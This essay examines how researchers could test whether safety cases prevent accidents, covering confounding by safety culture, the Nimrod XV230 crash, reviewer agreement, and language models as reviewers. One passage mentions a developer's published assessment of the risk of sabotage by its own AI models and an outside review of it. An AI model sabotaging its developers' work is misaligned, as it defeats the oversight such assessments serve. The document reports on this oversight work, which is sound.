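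Each average is correct for its own industry but doesn't apply to the other. A study of firms that volunteered, which are mostly careful, could therefore lead a regulator to impose a rule that increased accidents among the rest. Researchers should report the effect separately for firms that began with strong and weak cultures, because a single adjusted figure would hide the difference.

### Whether the best teams need a standard

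Standards may have helped the best teams even if, as several participants in the 2014 workshop thought, those teams would go on building safe software without them. Graydon and Holloway suggest that habits learned from a standard might improve developers' work even if nobody checked conformance. A team with twenty years of such habits might do well without the standard for some time, while a new team that had never used it did badly. Researchers who removed a standard and watched experienced teams for a year or two would miss this effect.

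Rushby raises a similar doubt about aviation in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*. He says DO-178B, the older version of the aircraft software standard, seems effective, but perhaps partly because of safety culture, experience and conservatism that the standard does not require. Relatively few companies build aircraft systems, and most have done so for a long time. Manufacturers such as Boeing and Airbus have worked closely with their suppliers. Company engineers approved by the American regulator do much of the checking, and they may know the system better than an outsider would.

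*Scientific Certification*, a set of talk slides by Rushby (2007), concludes that current practices may be insufficient without a safety culture. Some incidents support this doubt. Rushby calls several of the software flaws described in official reports egregious, and wonders how they got past the standard. He also argues that a certification regime should work on the strength of its explicit requirements. That test is demanding, but fair for a regulator who wants to apply the standard to newcomers.

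Outsourcing could test whether the standard is enough by itself. Companies have moved a great deal of software work to countries with no tradition of safety culture in the industry, while the standard has stayed much the same. If the standard is enough, the outsourced software should be as good as before. However, Rushby reports that the manufacturers also monitor these subcontractors less closely, and that outside consultants do the checking that employees used to do. Any of these changes could make the software worse. The companies do not publish their internal data, so outsiders learn about a flaw only when it causes an incident.

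### What else arrives with a safety case

A government that introduces safety cases usually changes several other things at the same time. Hopkins (2012), in *Explaining "Safety Case"*, describes what a mature regime contains, drawing mainly on the British and Australian offshore industries. He wrote for an American audience after the Deepwater Horizon disaster, and lists five features:

- Companies must identify every major hazard, plan controls for it, and check that the controls keep working.
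- Employees take part in preparing the safety case, and inspectors consult their elected representatives.
- The company has to make its case to the regulator, who accepts or rejects it.
- The regulator is competent, independent and well funded.
- The law imposes a general duty to reduce risks as low as reasonably practicable.

Only the requirement to make the case is specific to safety cases, and the other features could prevent accidents without it. Hopkins says fire protection standards are higher on rigs in British waters than in the Gulf of Mexico because the general duty lets the British regulator reject anything that falls short of good practice. He also says the regulator's staff must be able to argue with company risk managers as equals, which means paying them much more than inspectors usually earn. Better-paid inspectors might find more hazards whether or not they were reading safety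 cases.

Hopkins argues that the features depend on one another and that a working regime needs all five. If so, it makes no sense to ask what share of the benefit comes from the safety case. For example, if all five together halved accidents and any four achieved nothing, removing any one would lose the whole benefit. Each feature would then account for 100 per cent of the benefit, and the shares would add up to 500 per cent.

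Researchers can still ask what happens when a government adds the safety case requirement to a regime that already has the other four features, or what the whole package achieves in a country that starts with none of them. The United States is between these two cases. Hopkins finds that US rules already cover hazard management and, to a large extent, employee participation, so adopting his model would add the other three features at once. A fall in accidents afterwards would show that the three were worth having together.

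Hopkins's claim that all five criteria must be met for safety cases to work rests on experience and examples, and a comparison could contradict it. Sujan and Habli observe that most health systems do not meet the five criteria. If safety cases reduced harm in hospitals anyway, Hopkins would be wrong about at least one criterion. If they did not, his account would explain the failure, but so would the simpler theory that safety cases do not work.

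### The loss of Nimrod XV230

On 2 September 2006, Royal Air Force Nimrod XV230 finished refuelling in mid-air over southern Afghanistan. Within 90 seconds, the crew had warnings of fire and smoke. The fire had started in a part of the lower fuselage that they could not reach and that had no automatic fire suppression. The aircraft exploded six minutes after the first warning, killing all 14 people on board. *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* (Haddon-Cave, 2013) describes these events and the decades of decisions that led to them.

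Haddon-Cave's official report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), is the most detailed public account of how a safety case failed. Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod XV230* reprints its executive summary. Fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling and touched the cross-feed duct, a hot pipe. The danger came from design changes the manufacturers made in about 1969, 1979 and 1989.

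#### How the safety case missed the danger

Work on the Nimrod's safety case lasted from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost over £400,000, according to a passage of the review quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*. The defence company BAE Systems carried out the first two phases, and the Ministry of Defence's Nimrod project team the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser.

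The duct was on the list of hazards as number H73, but BAE Systems had not assessed it properly and left it "Open" and "Unclassified". The company left 40 per cent of all the hazards open and 30 per cent unclassified, but gave its customer the impression that the work was complete. The project team later classed H73 as "Tolerable". QinetiQ approved the work without reading any of BAE Systems' reports.

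Hopkins writes that the safety case failed to identify the hazards behind the crash, but engineers had recorded at least the duct hazard, and nobody followed it up competently. For anyone building a process theory, this suggests that a better technique for finding hazards would not have been enough.

The review blames a widespread belief that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. This record was weaker evidence than it sounded, because the refuelling modification dated from about 1989 and the Nimrod had spent less than half its service in the form that crashed. Its crews were also flying it harder, over Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq.

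Meanwhile the ministry went through years of cuts and reorganisation. Its logistics organisation had a target of cutting costs by 20 per cent in five years. A former senior officer told the review that under an earlier chief an officer had to be on top of airworthiness, but by 2004 he had to be on top of his budget to get ahead.

#### What the crash counts against

The crash shows that having a safety case does not make a system safe whatever the organisation is like. It is little evidence against the narrower claim that safety cases prevent accidents when competent people write them and an independent regulator examines them. Hopkins points out that the ministry approved the Nimrod's safety case internally, with no external regulator to challenge it. Haddon-Cave's finding that a careful safety case would have saved the aircraft supports the narrower claim. But he knew where the fire had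 started, while the engineers in 2004 had a long list of hazards and did not know which one mattered.

Regulators are usually interested in a third claim, that requiring safety cases makes organisations safer with the safety cultures they already have. The Nimrod is evidence against this, because a government can require a safety case but cannot make people prepare it with skill and care. The evidence is stronger because the Nimrod does not appear to be a one-off. The review called the ministry's safety case regime as a whole "ineffective and wasteful", and Haddon-Cave later listed failings he thought were common elsewhere, including excessive length, obscure language and too little input from the people who operate the equipment.

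It is harder to say whether the safety case made matters worse. The design flaws were much older than the safety case, so the aircraft might well have burned without it. But according to the review, the handover lulled the project team and QinetiQ into "a false sense of security". The same kind of duct ruptured on another Nimrod in November 2004, which the review says should have been a wake-up call. People might have reacted more strongly without a nearly finished safety case, but the summary does not establish this.

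In December 2009, Haddon-Cave welcomed the government's acceptance of 80 of the 84 recommendations in his *Nimrod Review* (2009). They included an independent airworthiness authority, a new structure of personal responsibility for safety, a new approach to safety cases and a new system of accident inquiries. If military flying has become safer since then, researchers cannot tell from accident figures how much the new safety cases contributed, because the other reforms may also have had an effect.

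### When every failure counts as bad practice

People who defend safety cases often attribute failures to how people use them. Hopkins quotes a 2010 conference paper by Fitzgerald and Breen, who conclude that the safety case is effective "when properly applied" and that legitimate criticisms concern implementation. They may be right, but if the main sign of improper application is that an accident happened, no accident could disprove their claim.

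Hindsight can produce convincing figures in support of such a claim. Suppose 100 installations have safety cases whose quality has no effect on leaks, and 20 of the installations later have a serious leak. Reviewers who know which installations leaked then rate the safety case as poor for 18 of the 20 that leaked and 24 of the 80 that did not. The leak rate is 43 per cent among the 42 installations with "poor" safety cases and 3 per cent among the 58 with "good" ones, so good safety cases appear to prevent nine leaks in ten. If the reviewers had rated the safety cases before any leak, the two rates would have been about equal.

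Rating the documents in advance removes hindsight bias but not confounding. Careful firms probably write better safety cases and also have fewer accidents for other reasons. If every firm with a strong culture in the earlier example wrote a good safety case and every firm with a weak culture wrote a poor one, good safety cases would appear to cut accidents by 75 per cent even if they prevented none.

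Medical researchers have a similar problem with patients who do not take their pills. They usually count each patient in the group they were randomly assigned to, even if the patient did not take the pills. A study of a safety case rule should likewise include every firm the rule covers. If all firms start with the same accident rate, and 60 per cent write proper safety cases and halve their accidents while the rest gain nothing, the rule prevents 30 per cent of accidents. A regulator should expect that 30 per cent reduction, even though the method prevents 50 per cent of accidents at firms that use it well.

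To make "effective when properly applied" testable, its defenders would have to commit themselves before anyone knows the outcomes. They should publish the following:

1. **The conditions, in a form that an outsider can check.** For example, a regulator outside the operator's organisation has accepted the safety case, the independent adviser has read every report, and no serious hazard is still open.
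2. **Who will judge whether each organisation meets them, and when.** The assessors should record their verdicts at the start and have no chance to revise them after an accident.
3. **The effect they predict, and the result that would prove them wrong.** They might predict at least 25 per cent fewer major leaks than under a named alternative, and agree to drop the claim if the confidence interval excludes a reduction that large.
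4. **How many organisations they expect to qualify.** If only one in ten can meet the conditions, halving accidents there would prevent about 5 per cent of accidents across the industry, assuming similar rates to begin with.

The Nimrod's safety case would have failed the first two of the example conditions in March 2005, more than a year before the crash. It might have met the third on paper, because the project team classed the duct hazard as "Tolerable" instead of leaving it open, so assessors would also have to check how hazards were closed. Even so, blaming bad practice is more than hindsight here. But investigators examined the Nimrod this closely because it had crashed. If nine in ten military safety cases were just as bad, a poor safety case would do little to explain why this aircraft was lost. To find out, researchers would need to apply the same checks to a random sample of aircraft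 that did not crash.

### Ways to hold culture constant

#### Comparing projects within one firm

Projects in the same firm share senior managers, training and much of their culture, so if a firm writes safety cases for only some projects, researchers can compare those with the rest. But the firm probably writes them for its most dangerous projects, which can hide a benefit. Suppose that without safety cases, dangerous projects would have 4 serious faults each and routine ones 2. If safety cases halve the faults in the dangerous projects, both groups will have 2 faults per project and the comparison will show no effect.

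An experiment can separate the method from the culture by having people do the same job in different ways. Daniels suggests taking open-source software such as OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, and verifying it to different levels of DO-178B. One team would work to Level D. Another would work to Level C and then do the additional work for Levels B and A in turn. The steps from C to A compare a team with itself, so differences in culture between firms cannot explain the results. The step from D to C compares two teams, and the better team might find more defects at any level. Using several pairs of teams and assigning the levels at random would solve this. The experiment would measure defects found for a given effort, so it would not show how the level affects accidents.

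Comparing an organisation with itself over time is less reliable, because its culture can change within a few years. The Ministry of Defence made safety cases compulsory for military aircraft in September 2002, while it was making cuts. Researchers comparing its safety record before and after that date could blame safety cases for damage the cuts had done.

#### Mandates

When a rule requires both careful and careless firms to use a method, safety culture no longer determines which firms adopt it. Researchers then need to compare these firms with themselves before the rule took effect, or with firms the rule does not cover. A rule that applies only to sites above a certain size is especially useful, because sites just above and just below the limit should have similar safety cultures.

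Even when a method is mandatory, its effect depends on culture, since careless firms can comply on paper, as the ministry did with the Nimrod. A mandate also tends to introduce the other items on Hopkins's list, and it doesn't make effects on rare accidents easier to measure. In 1999 Britain introduced a safety case regime for onshore sites with major accident hazards. Hopkins calls a 2006 report for the British regulator probably the most serious attempt to produce data on the effectiveness of such a regime. The report found no direct evidence that the rules were reducing the risk of major accidents, though the researchers had not expected to see a statistically robust effect on such rare events.

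#### Culture surveys

Where neither approach is possible, researchers can try to measure culture with a questionnaire and adjust for the answers. This removes the confounding only if the measurement is accurate. Safety cases have no effect in the firms in the table, but they would still appear to reduce accidents if the questionnaire put one firm in five in the wrong category. Among firms rated strong, adopters would have 1.18 accidents and non-adopters 2.11. Among firms rated weak, the figures would be 2.50 and 3.71. With equal numbers of adopters and non-adopters, the adjusted reduction would be about 37 per cent. The unadjusted reduction is entirely bias, and the adjustment would remove less than a quarter of it.

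The true error rate may be higher than one in five. Graydon and Holloway warn that the people who answer a survey may not represent the rest, that the wording of a question can easily skew the response, and that surveys show only what people know or think. This last limitation matters in a complacent organisation because what people think is the problem there. Staff who sincerely believed that the Nimrod was safe anyway might have given their employer high marks for safety.

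Records of behaviour are harder to distort, although a firm with something to hide may keep poor records. Before a firm adopts the method, researchers could note how much safety-critical maintenance is overdue, how long known hazards stay unresolved, and how often managers have stopped work over a safety concern. They should choose these measures before looking at accident rates and take them early enough that the safety case cannot have influenced them.

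## Obtaining real safety cases and rating their quality

To find out whether good safety cases prevent more accidents than poor ones, researchers have to read a representative sample of real safety cases and agree on which are good. Few owners publish their safety cases, and the ones that outsiders can read are not typical. Even with full access, reviewers may disagree about quality, or agree on a score that has little to do with safety.

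### Why owners keep safety cases private

A safety case explains in one place how a system works, how it could fail, and why its owner thinks the remaining risk is acceptable. A competitor could learn from it how a manufacturer solved a design problem or how often its components fail, and an attacker could learn how to defeat the safeguards. The collider case lists ways the signal to remove the beam might not get through, and a similar list for a chemical plant would help a saboteur.

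Legal liability may discourage openness even more, because an honest safety case records doubts and rejected improvements. A British operator who rejects a safeguard as too costly has to explain that decision. If someone later dies in an accident that the safeguard would have prevented, the family's lawyers can quote the explanation in court. A company that expects outsiders to see its safety case therefore has a reason to write less frankly.

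Size is another obstacle. The safety case for an air traffic control system can exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 supporting documents. The owner would have to check all of this material for secrets before releasing it. A researcher who received only the main document could follow the argument but not check the evidence.

### How the published remainder misleads

Textbook authors write short safety cases to teach a notation, and include only the flaws they want to discuss. Companies publish the safety cases they are proud of. Accident investigators publish extracts from safety cases that failed, such as the Nimrod's. The collider case is none of these, but its writers worked from public documents, so it does not show what engineers produce when a manager is waiting for approval.

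Pooling safety cases published by accident investigators with those published by system owners can make quality and accidents look related when they are not. Suppose an industry has 1,000 safety cases, 300 of them poor, and quality has no effect on accidents. Ten systems have an accident, three of them with poor safety cases, and investigators publish all ten safety cases. Owners of accident-free systems publish 20 safety cases, all chosen because they are good. In the pooled sample, all three poor safety cases come from systems that had accidents, compared with 7 of the 27 good ones.

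| Published safety cases | Accident | No accident | Share with an accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 7 | 20 | 26% |
| Poor | 3 | 0 | 100% |

Across the industry, 1 per cent of systems have an accident whether their safety case is good or poor, but among the 30 published safety cases, a poor one seems to make an accident almost four times as likely. This error would remain even if reviewers rated every document without knowing whether there had been an accident, so it does not come from hindsight.

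### What a review of unpublished safety cases found

NHS Digital, which provided data and IT systems for health care in England, received safety case reports from hospitals and software manufacturers. *What is the Safety Case for Health IT?* (Habli, White and colleagues, 2018) combined a review of 20 of these reports with three workshops for 34 engineers, clinicians and safety assessors. The reports covered systems for electronic prescribing, maternity care and bed management, among others. The researchers wanted to know whether they supported the argument implicit in the English standards, that a system is safe because its owner has identified the hazards and either reduced each risk to an acceptable level or shown that the clinical benefits outweigh it.

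They often could not tell, because the evidence lacked detail and clarity. Most of the reports did not describe the system and its clinical setting in detail. Some hazards were purely technical, such as "network unavailability", with no explanation of how they might harm a patient. Others, such as "wrong prescription", were so general that they could apply to any hospital. Workshop participants said that health organisations often reused the manufacturer's list of hazards, sometimes without adapting it to their own wards.

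Participants also said that some people started with the risk rating they had in mind and chose the severity and likelihood afterwards, while others confused the likelihood of a hazard with the likelihood of harm. Late electronic prescriptions may be fairly common, but they seldom harm anyone if the ward has a paper backup, so confusing the two likelihoods makes the risk look too high. The review was more favourable about the involvement of clinicians and about the standards, which had given organisations a systematic way to manage risk.

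These findings are good evidence that weak safety cases were common, but they are not measurements. Habli and colleagues treated the documents as a secondary source and do not say how many of the 20 had each weakness. NHS Digital's clinical safety team chose the reports, invited the participants and supplied the five reviewers, and some reports came from NHS Digital itself. The team's criticism is more credible because one might expect it to be lenient about documents it had already handled. Only one reviewer read each report, so agreement between reviewers cannot be calculated. The study also did not compare the reports with later incidents.

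Even a random sample of 20 would have given only a rough estimate. If 15 of the 20 had lacked a proper description of the system, the true share could have been anywhere from about 50 to 90 per cent.

Freedom of information requests reach more organisations but yield less detail. In early 2025, researchers sent such requests to 239 NHS organisations in England, and 204 replied. According to Digital Health's *More than 70% of NHS DHTs have no clinical safety assurance*, over 10,000 of the digital technologies these organisations reported, or 70 per cent, had no documented safety assurance. Some documentation may exist that the people answering could not find. But if the figure is roughly right, only about 4,300 technologies had any documentation, and even a perfect random sample of safety cases would leave out the rest and describe the more careful part of the health service.

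### Ways to give researchers access

#### Anonymised release

Some workshop participants wanted the health service to publish anonymised hazard logs. This would help hospitals writing their first safety case, which Sujan and Habli confirm have few public examples to learn from. It would help researchers less, because the main weakness in the 20 reports was missing detail about the local setting, and an editor has to delete the same detail to hide a hospital's identity. A reader could not tell whether the hospital had failed to describe its wards or the editor had removed the description. In industries with only a few manufacturers, experts would recognise the system even after anonymisation.

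#### A trusted broker

A university or statistical agency could hold complete safety cases under contract, have its own staff rate them, and release only totals. This would protect trade secrets and security, but it would protect companies from lawsuits only if the law prevented courts from demanding the files.

A broker that relied on volunteers would also attract the better companies. If 45 of 60 companies with good safety cases took part, but only 10 of 40 with poor ones, 18 per cent of the collected cases would be poor, compared with 40 per cent across all 100 companies.

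The broker should ask for more than the final document. A safety case with no open doubts may have survived hard questioning or never been questioned, and the final text can look the same either way. Reasons for doubting a claim or its evidence are called defeaters. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) reviews 46 publications and finds that engineers record defeaters inconsistently and often lose the discussion that led them to accept or reject one. It also points out that rejected arguments can be as informative as accepted ones. The paper proposes cards that record who raised a doubt, why, and how the engineers dealt with it. So far the researchers have tried the cards on two example systems but haven't tested whether they help reviewers.

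#### Sampling by the regulator

Regulators already have safety cases from both careful and careless companies, and often incident reports about the same systems. They could draw a random sample of the safety cases and let outside readers rate them under a duty of confidentiality. Outsiders are important because the regulator accepted these safety cases and may not want to learn that it should have refused some.

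To study accidents, the regulator should sample systems that have had incidents at a higher rate than the others. Suppose 50 of 1,000 systems have had a serious incident. Researchers read the safety cases of all 50 and of 150 others chosen at random, using the versions that existed before any incident and without knowing which group each belongs to. If 50 per cent of the safety cases in the first group are poor and 30 per cent in the second, the difference is 2.5 times its standard deviation. Reading all 950 of the others would raise this only to 2.8, because the study would still have just 50 systems with incidents. Reading 200 safety cases instead of 1,000 makes the study affordable, but safety culture could still confound the comparison.

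#### A duty to publish

A legal duty to publish safety cases would stop companies from opting out or releasing only their most impressive ones. However, companies would write with the public and their own lawyers in mind, and might move the frank discussion into documents the law did not cover. They would also need permission to remove secrets. California's 2025 law on frontier AI handles redaction sensibly. Large developers must publish their safety frameworks, but may redact them to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. With a similar rule for safety cases, readers would at least know that something was missing.

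Without such a duty, developers decide what to show. Aurora completed a safety case before it began running driverless lorries in Texas in 2025, but published a report describing its approach instead of the full case. In October 2025, the AI developer Anthropic published a report arguing that the risk of sabotage by its models was very low, together with a review by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. METR agreed that the risk was very low but doubted parts of the argument and evidence. A critical review like this is more useful than a certificate. But Anthropic chose both the document and the reviewer, so this example is weak evidence of what other developers' unpublished documents contain.

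### What a quality rating might measure

Researchers need to define quality because a reviewer can accept a safety case's conclusion and still find its argument poor, as METR's verdict illustrates.

A reviewer of a hospital's safety case for an electronic prescribing system could check that it conforms to the notation, for instance that every claim in the diagram is a statement that could be true or false and has something beneath it. She could check its completeness by asking whether it covers all the important hazards, including doctors who ignore alerts because there are too many. To judge soundness, she would ask whether the evidence justifies the conclusion. Finally, she could try to find out whether the system really is acceptably safe, as the case concludes.

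A safety case can do well on one of these and badly on another. A perfectly drawn diagram may omit the ignored alerts. A safety case that includes every hazard may rely on staff training to control most of them, although the NHS workshop participants regarded training as a weak safeguard. A system may be safe even if its safety case is badly argued. Sound reasoning can also lead to a false conclusion if a laboratory has made a mistake in a test report.

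The properties also differ in how long they take to check. Software can check much of the notation in seconds, but it may take years of operation to establish whether the conclusion is true. Researchers will therefore be tempted to rate only the notation and treat that rating as a measure of the safety case's quality.

Soundness is a reasonable compromise, and reviewers have some help in judging it. *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (Greenwell, Knight and colleagues, 2006) lists common errors in reasoning, drawn from general works on logic and from errors found in real safety arguments. They include leaving out important evidence and generalising from too few examples. The study does not show that systems with more fallacies in their safety cases have more accidents. A simple count of fallacies would also be a poor measure, because one careless step about the brakes matters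 more than ten about the colour of warning labels.

### Do reviewers agree?

Reviewers can appear to agree well simply because they accept nearly everything. Suppose two reviewers read the same 100 safety cases and each accepts 85.

| | Second reviewer accepts | Second reviewer rejects |
|---|---|---|
| First reviewer accepts | 75 | 10 |
| First reviewer rejects | 10 | 5 |

They agree on 80 of the 100, which sounds good. But two people who each accepted 85 per cent at random would agree on 0.85² + 0.15², or 74.5 per cent. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

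kappa = (0.80 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745) ≈ 0.22

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. In the table, where kappa is 0.22, the second reviewer would accept 10 of the 15 safety cases that the first rejects. If each reviewer had accepted only half of the cases and they had still agreed on 80 per cent, kappa would have been 0.60. Researchers should therefore report the whole table and make sure the sample contains enough weak safety cases. A regulator's final decision can't replace a rating, because a regulator may refuse no safety cases at all. HSE refused none for existing offshore installations.

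Few published experiments test how consistently people rate safety arguments. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016) describes one in which 31 master's students rated short arguments on a five-point scale and later rated the same arguments again. A student's two ratings typically differed by 0.62 to 1.03 points, depending on the type of argument.

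This inconsistency weakens any correlation between ratings and accidents. The reliability of a rating is the share of its variation that reflects real differences between safety cases rather than error. If the students' ratings had a standard deviation of one point, their reliability would be between about 0.47 and 0.81. These figures are for one person repeating her own judgement, and two people would probably agree less. Professional reviewers might be more consistent, though the safety cases they review would also be much longer.

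Suppose the true correlation between the quality of a safety case and the safety of the system is 0.40, and a single reader's rating has a reliability of 0.5. The correlation researchers should expect to see is:

0.40 × √0.5 ≈ 0.28

This assumes an error-free measure of safety. If that measure also has a reliability of 0.5, the expected correlation falls to 0.20. A weak correlation may therefore mean that quality hardly matters, or that reviewers cannot recognise it.

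Averaging several readers' ratings reduces the problem, provided their errors are independent. The table shows how many safety cases the researchers need for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the correlation.

| Readers per safety case | Reliability of the average | Expected correlation | Safety cases needed | Total readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 96 | 96 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 71 | 142 |
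| 4 | 0.80 | 0.36 | 59 | 236 |
| Perfect rating | 1.00 | 0.40 | 47 | – |

If the readers' time is the main limit, having one person read each of 96 safety cases takes the least reading time. If safety cases are harder to get than readers, as they usually are, it is better to have four people read each of 59. In either plan, at least two people should read some of the safety cases, since otherwise the researchers cannot estimate the reliability of the ratings. Adding readers does not correct errors that all of them share, such as rating a safety case too highly because its diagrams are tidy.

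Reviewers also disagree for reasons that better training might not remove. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (Diemert, Shortt and Weber, 2024) lists subjectivity among the barriers that practitioners reported. It also describes a disagreement about defeaters, which are doubts raised against a claim. After engineers have answered a doubt, some experts think confidence in the claim only returns to its earlier level, while others think it should be higher because the claim has survived a challenge. Two reviewers could therefore agree on every fact in a safety case and still rate it differently.

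One proposed score for a safety case, the number of doubts answered out of the number raised, can be higher for a team that avoids hard questions. A team that raises 20 trivial doubts and answers them all scores 20 out of 20, while a team that raises 5 serious ones and answers 4 scores 4 out of 5.

### Calculating confidence instead of judging it

Some researchers want to replace the reviewer's overall impression with a calculation. An analyst rates each item of evidence, and a formula combines the ratings into a figure for the main safety claim. Graydon and Holloway examined 12 such proposals. Five use Bayesian networks, which combine probabilities. Six use theories that distinguish evidence against a claim from a lack of evidence, and one uses weighted averages.

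For each of the 12 formulas, they looked for a case in which it gave an implausible answer, and they found one for nine. Of the other three, two came without an example they could reproduce, and the third came with one that was unsuitable for the purpose.

One of their counterexamples concerns a system with 21 hazards. Formal verification, a mathematical check that software meets its specification, supports the claim that engineers have eliminated 20 of the hazards. The analyst gives each of these claims a rating of 0.80. Other analysis and testing support the claim about the last hazard, which receives 0.81. The formula gives every hazard the same weight:

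(20 × 0.80 + 0.81) / 21 ≈ 0.80

Then the verification for one hazard turns out badly, and the analyst lowers its rating to 0.05:

(19 × 0.80 + 0.05 + 0.81) / 21 ≈ 0.76

There is now strong evidence that one hazard remains, so a sensible engineer would stop and investigate. But the overall figure has hardly changed. With 100 hazards, it would fall by less than 0.01.

The result also depends on how the engineers divide up the hazards. If they had listed the 19 well-controlled hazards as one, the figure would be (0.80 + 0.05 + 0.81) / 3, or about 0.55, for the same system and evidence. Graydon and Holloway give 0.079, which does not seem to follow from the formula. Their general point still holds with the corrected figure, although the change is smaller than they suggest.

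Dangerous hazards should have more weight, but these proposals use equal weights in their examples and do not explain how to choose others. Unequal weights would not help with every counterexample either. In another proposal, when the analyst's confidence that the list of hazards was complete fell from 99.9 to 0.1 per cent, confidence in the system's safety fell only from 90 to 86 per cent.

There is little evidence for the formulas. The student experiment tested one of them and found that its results differed from the students' ratings by about as much as the students differed from themselves. That is encouraging, but the researchers had used the same ratings to set up the formula, and the students could have been wrong. For a second proposal, researchers gave 21 safety experts a presentation and asked whether the technique would make assessments more accurate. Thirteen agreed and eight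 were neutral. The experts may have wanted to be polite after the presentation, and they had no data on accuracy.

None of this shows that calculation is worse than judgement. Graydon and Holloway were looking for failures, and a formula that sometimes gives absurd answers could still be more accurate on average than an unaided reviewer. To find out, researchers would have to compare the two on many real safety cases. Graydon and Holloway suggest checking whether different analysts get similar results, whether different but acceptable arguments for the same system get similar scores, and whether higher confidence goes with fewer accidents. They warn that consistency alone is weak evidence, since a method that always reports "medium" confidence is perfectly consistent.

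### Language models as reviewers

A person may need days to read a 500-page safety case. A regulator could instead have a language model rate every safety case it holds, and run the model on its own computers so that no document leaves its premises.

An early test shows how easily researchers can measure the wrong skill. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases*, Khakzad Shahandashti, Belle and colleagues (2024) asked an OpenAI model 22 questions about a notation for safety arguments that includes defeaters. The questions tested its knowledge of the notation rather than its ability to create defeaters. Two experts rated each answer from 1 (totally correct) to 5 (incorrect), and the average was 1.40, which the researchers compare to a grade of A.

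But the questions tested whether the model knew the notation. Some asked it to list the types of defeater, and others asked it to make up a claim and a reason to doubt it. None required it to find a flaw in a real safety case, which the researchers left for later work. The two experts' ratings had a correlation of 0.75, but correlation doesn't measure whether they gave the same marks. It would have been perfect even if one expert had always marked exactly one point lower. Models have also improved so much since then that the result is weak evidence of what a current one can do.

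Later research has not filled this gap. Gohar and colleagues observe that work on defeaters, including work that uses language models, has concentrated on finding them while engineers are first developing the safety case. Much less of it deals with the records that an auditor or later reviewer would need.

Graydon and Lehman (2025), in *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, criticise the enthusiasm for these tools. They noticed that American agencies were already discussing automation in certification, and that a Federal Aviation Administration roadmap suggested generating certification documents automatically. The two NASA researchers set out to see whether there was "any science behind the buzz". They rightly place the burden of proof on those who propose the tools. A fluent answer is especially weak evidence here, because an argument written by a model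 can have the correct structure and still be incoherent or lack an essential link to the evidence.

A model can also seem more reliable than it is. Khakzad Shahandashti and colleagues fixed a setting so that the model would give the same answer to the same question every time. This makes an experiment easier to repeat but does not make the answers more accurate. Without that setting, researchers could average ten different readings by one model, but the average would still contain any error the model makes every time. It would therefore be a mistake to count these readings as ten independent readers in the earlier table. The problem could be worse if the same model had also written the safety case, because it might not notice what it had left out.

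Having a model write safety cases may do harm that no rating of the documents can detect. Bloomfield (2025), in *People struggle to produce good assurance cases*, distinguishes people who produce good assurance cases because they struggle from people who produce them despite struggling. If engineers learn about their system through the struggle, a model that writes the safety case for them could produce a better document but leave them knowing less. Researchers who rated only the documents would record an improvement.

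### Scores that assume the method works

Reviewers often take their checklist from the same guidance that engineers used to write the safety case. Their scores then measure how closely the engineers followed the guidance, but not whether it was worth following. If a standard required a document format that did nothing for safety, engineers trained in that standard would still score well for using it.

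Graydon and Holloway give a more realistic example. In one of the 12 proposals, an analyst answers four questions about a hazard log, including whether a different person checked it and whether there is information about the staff's competence. Suppose one notoriously incompetent engineer writes the log and another checks it. A manager has documented their independence, both have attended the required training, and their records contain plenty of information showing that they are incompetent. The analyst can still answer yes to every question, and the formula then gives very high confidence in the log.

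Comparing scores with accidents avoids part of this problem, because the checklist does not determine how many accidents happen. But a total score can still make useless rules look effective. Suppose a checklist has ten rules, one of which requires someone to answer every serious doubt before the system goes into service, and only that rule prevents accidents. If careful companies follow all ten rules and careless ones follow few, the companies with high scores will have fewer accidents, and every rule will appear to work. To find the rule that matters, researchers have to change one rule at a time and measure the result against something the rules do not define, such as a set of known faults in the system.

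## Testing the method on systems with known flaws

Researchers who plant flaws in a system know what there is to find and do not have to wait for accidents. They can give the same flawed design to many teams, randomly assign some to write a safety case, and have the others spend the same time on an alternative, such as further hazard analysis. They then count the planted flaws each team finds and the false problems it reports. The second group shows how teams perform without a safety case, and random assignment prevents the most careful teams from choosing the method for themselves. The experiment could also test whether writing a safety case exposes gaps or encourages confirmation bias.

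### Running the experiment

Researchers might test the methods on an infusion pump with ten planted flaws. They should copy the flaws from real incidents where they can, and vary them. One might be a requirement that lets an alarm sound too late, and another a test report for an older version of the software. Researchers who favour safety cases may unconsciously plant flaws that a safety case is good at exposing, so someone who does not know which methods the study compares should choose the flaws.

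Flaws can also interact. Hayhurst (2008), in *Guidance and Control Software Project Data Volume 4*, reports that earlier experiments for NASA found some faults that hid the effects of others and some that caused errors only in combination. The researchers should therefore check that each planted flaw still causes the intended failure when the other nine are present.

The teams will know which method they are using, but they need not know how many flaws there are or which result the researchers expect. Some parts of the pump should contain no planted flaws, so that a team cannot score well by objecting to everything. The scorers should not know which group a team belonged to. They would easily recognise a safety case, so every team should submit its findings as a plain list.

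Each team gets the same time, say 40 hours, including time spent drawing diagrams and writing. Both groups also need equal training, because otherwise a poor result for safety cases might only show that the engineers had never written one.

A finding should count only if the team identifies the flaw and explains how it could hurt a patient, since "the software may be unreliable" would match almost anything. False reports matter because somebody has to check them. If one team finds seven flaws and reports 20 false problems, while another finds six and reports two, the first has found one more flaw but created 19 more reports to check. At four hours a report, that is 76 hours of extra work. But a report that matches no planted flaw may still be right, because the original pump could have had flaws of its own. An independent panel should examine these reports so that teams aren't penalized for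 finding real flaws that nobody planted.

The analysis should compare teams rather than individual flaws. Ten teams looking for ten flaws produce 100 results, but these are not independent, because a good team tends to find most of the flaws. A team that gives up on its safety case halfway should still count as part of the safety case group, just as medical researchers keep counting patients who stop taking their pills.

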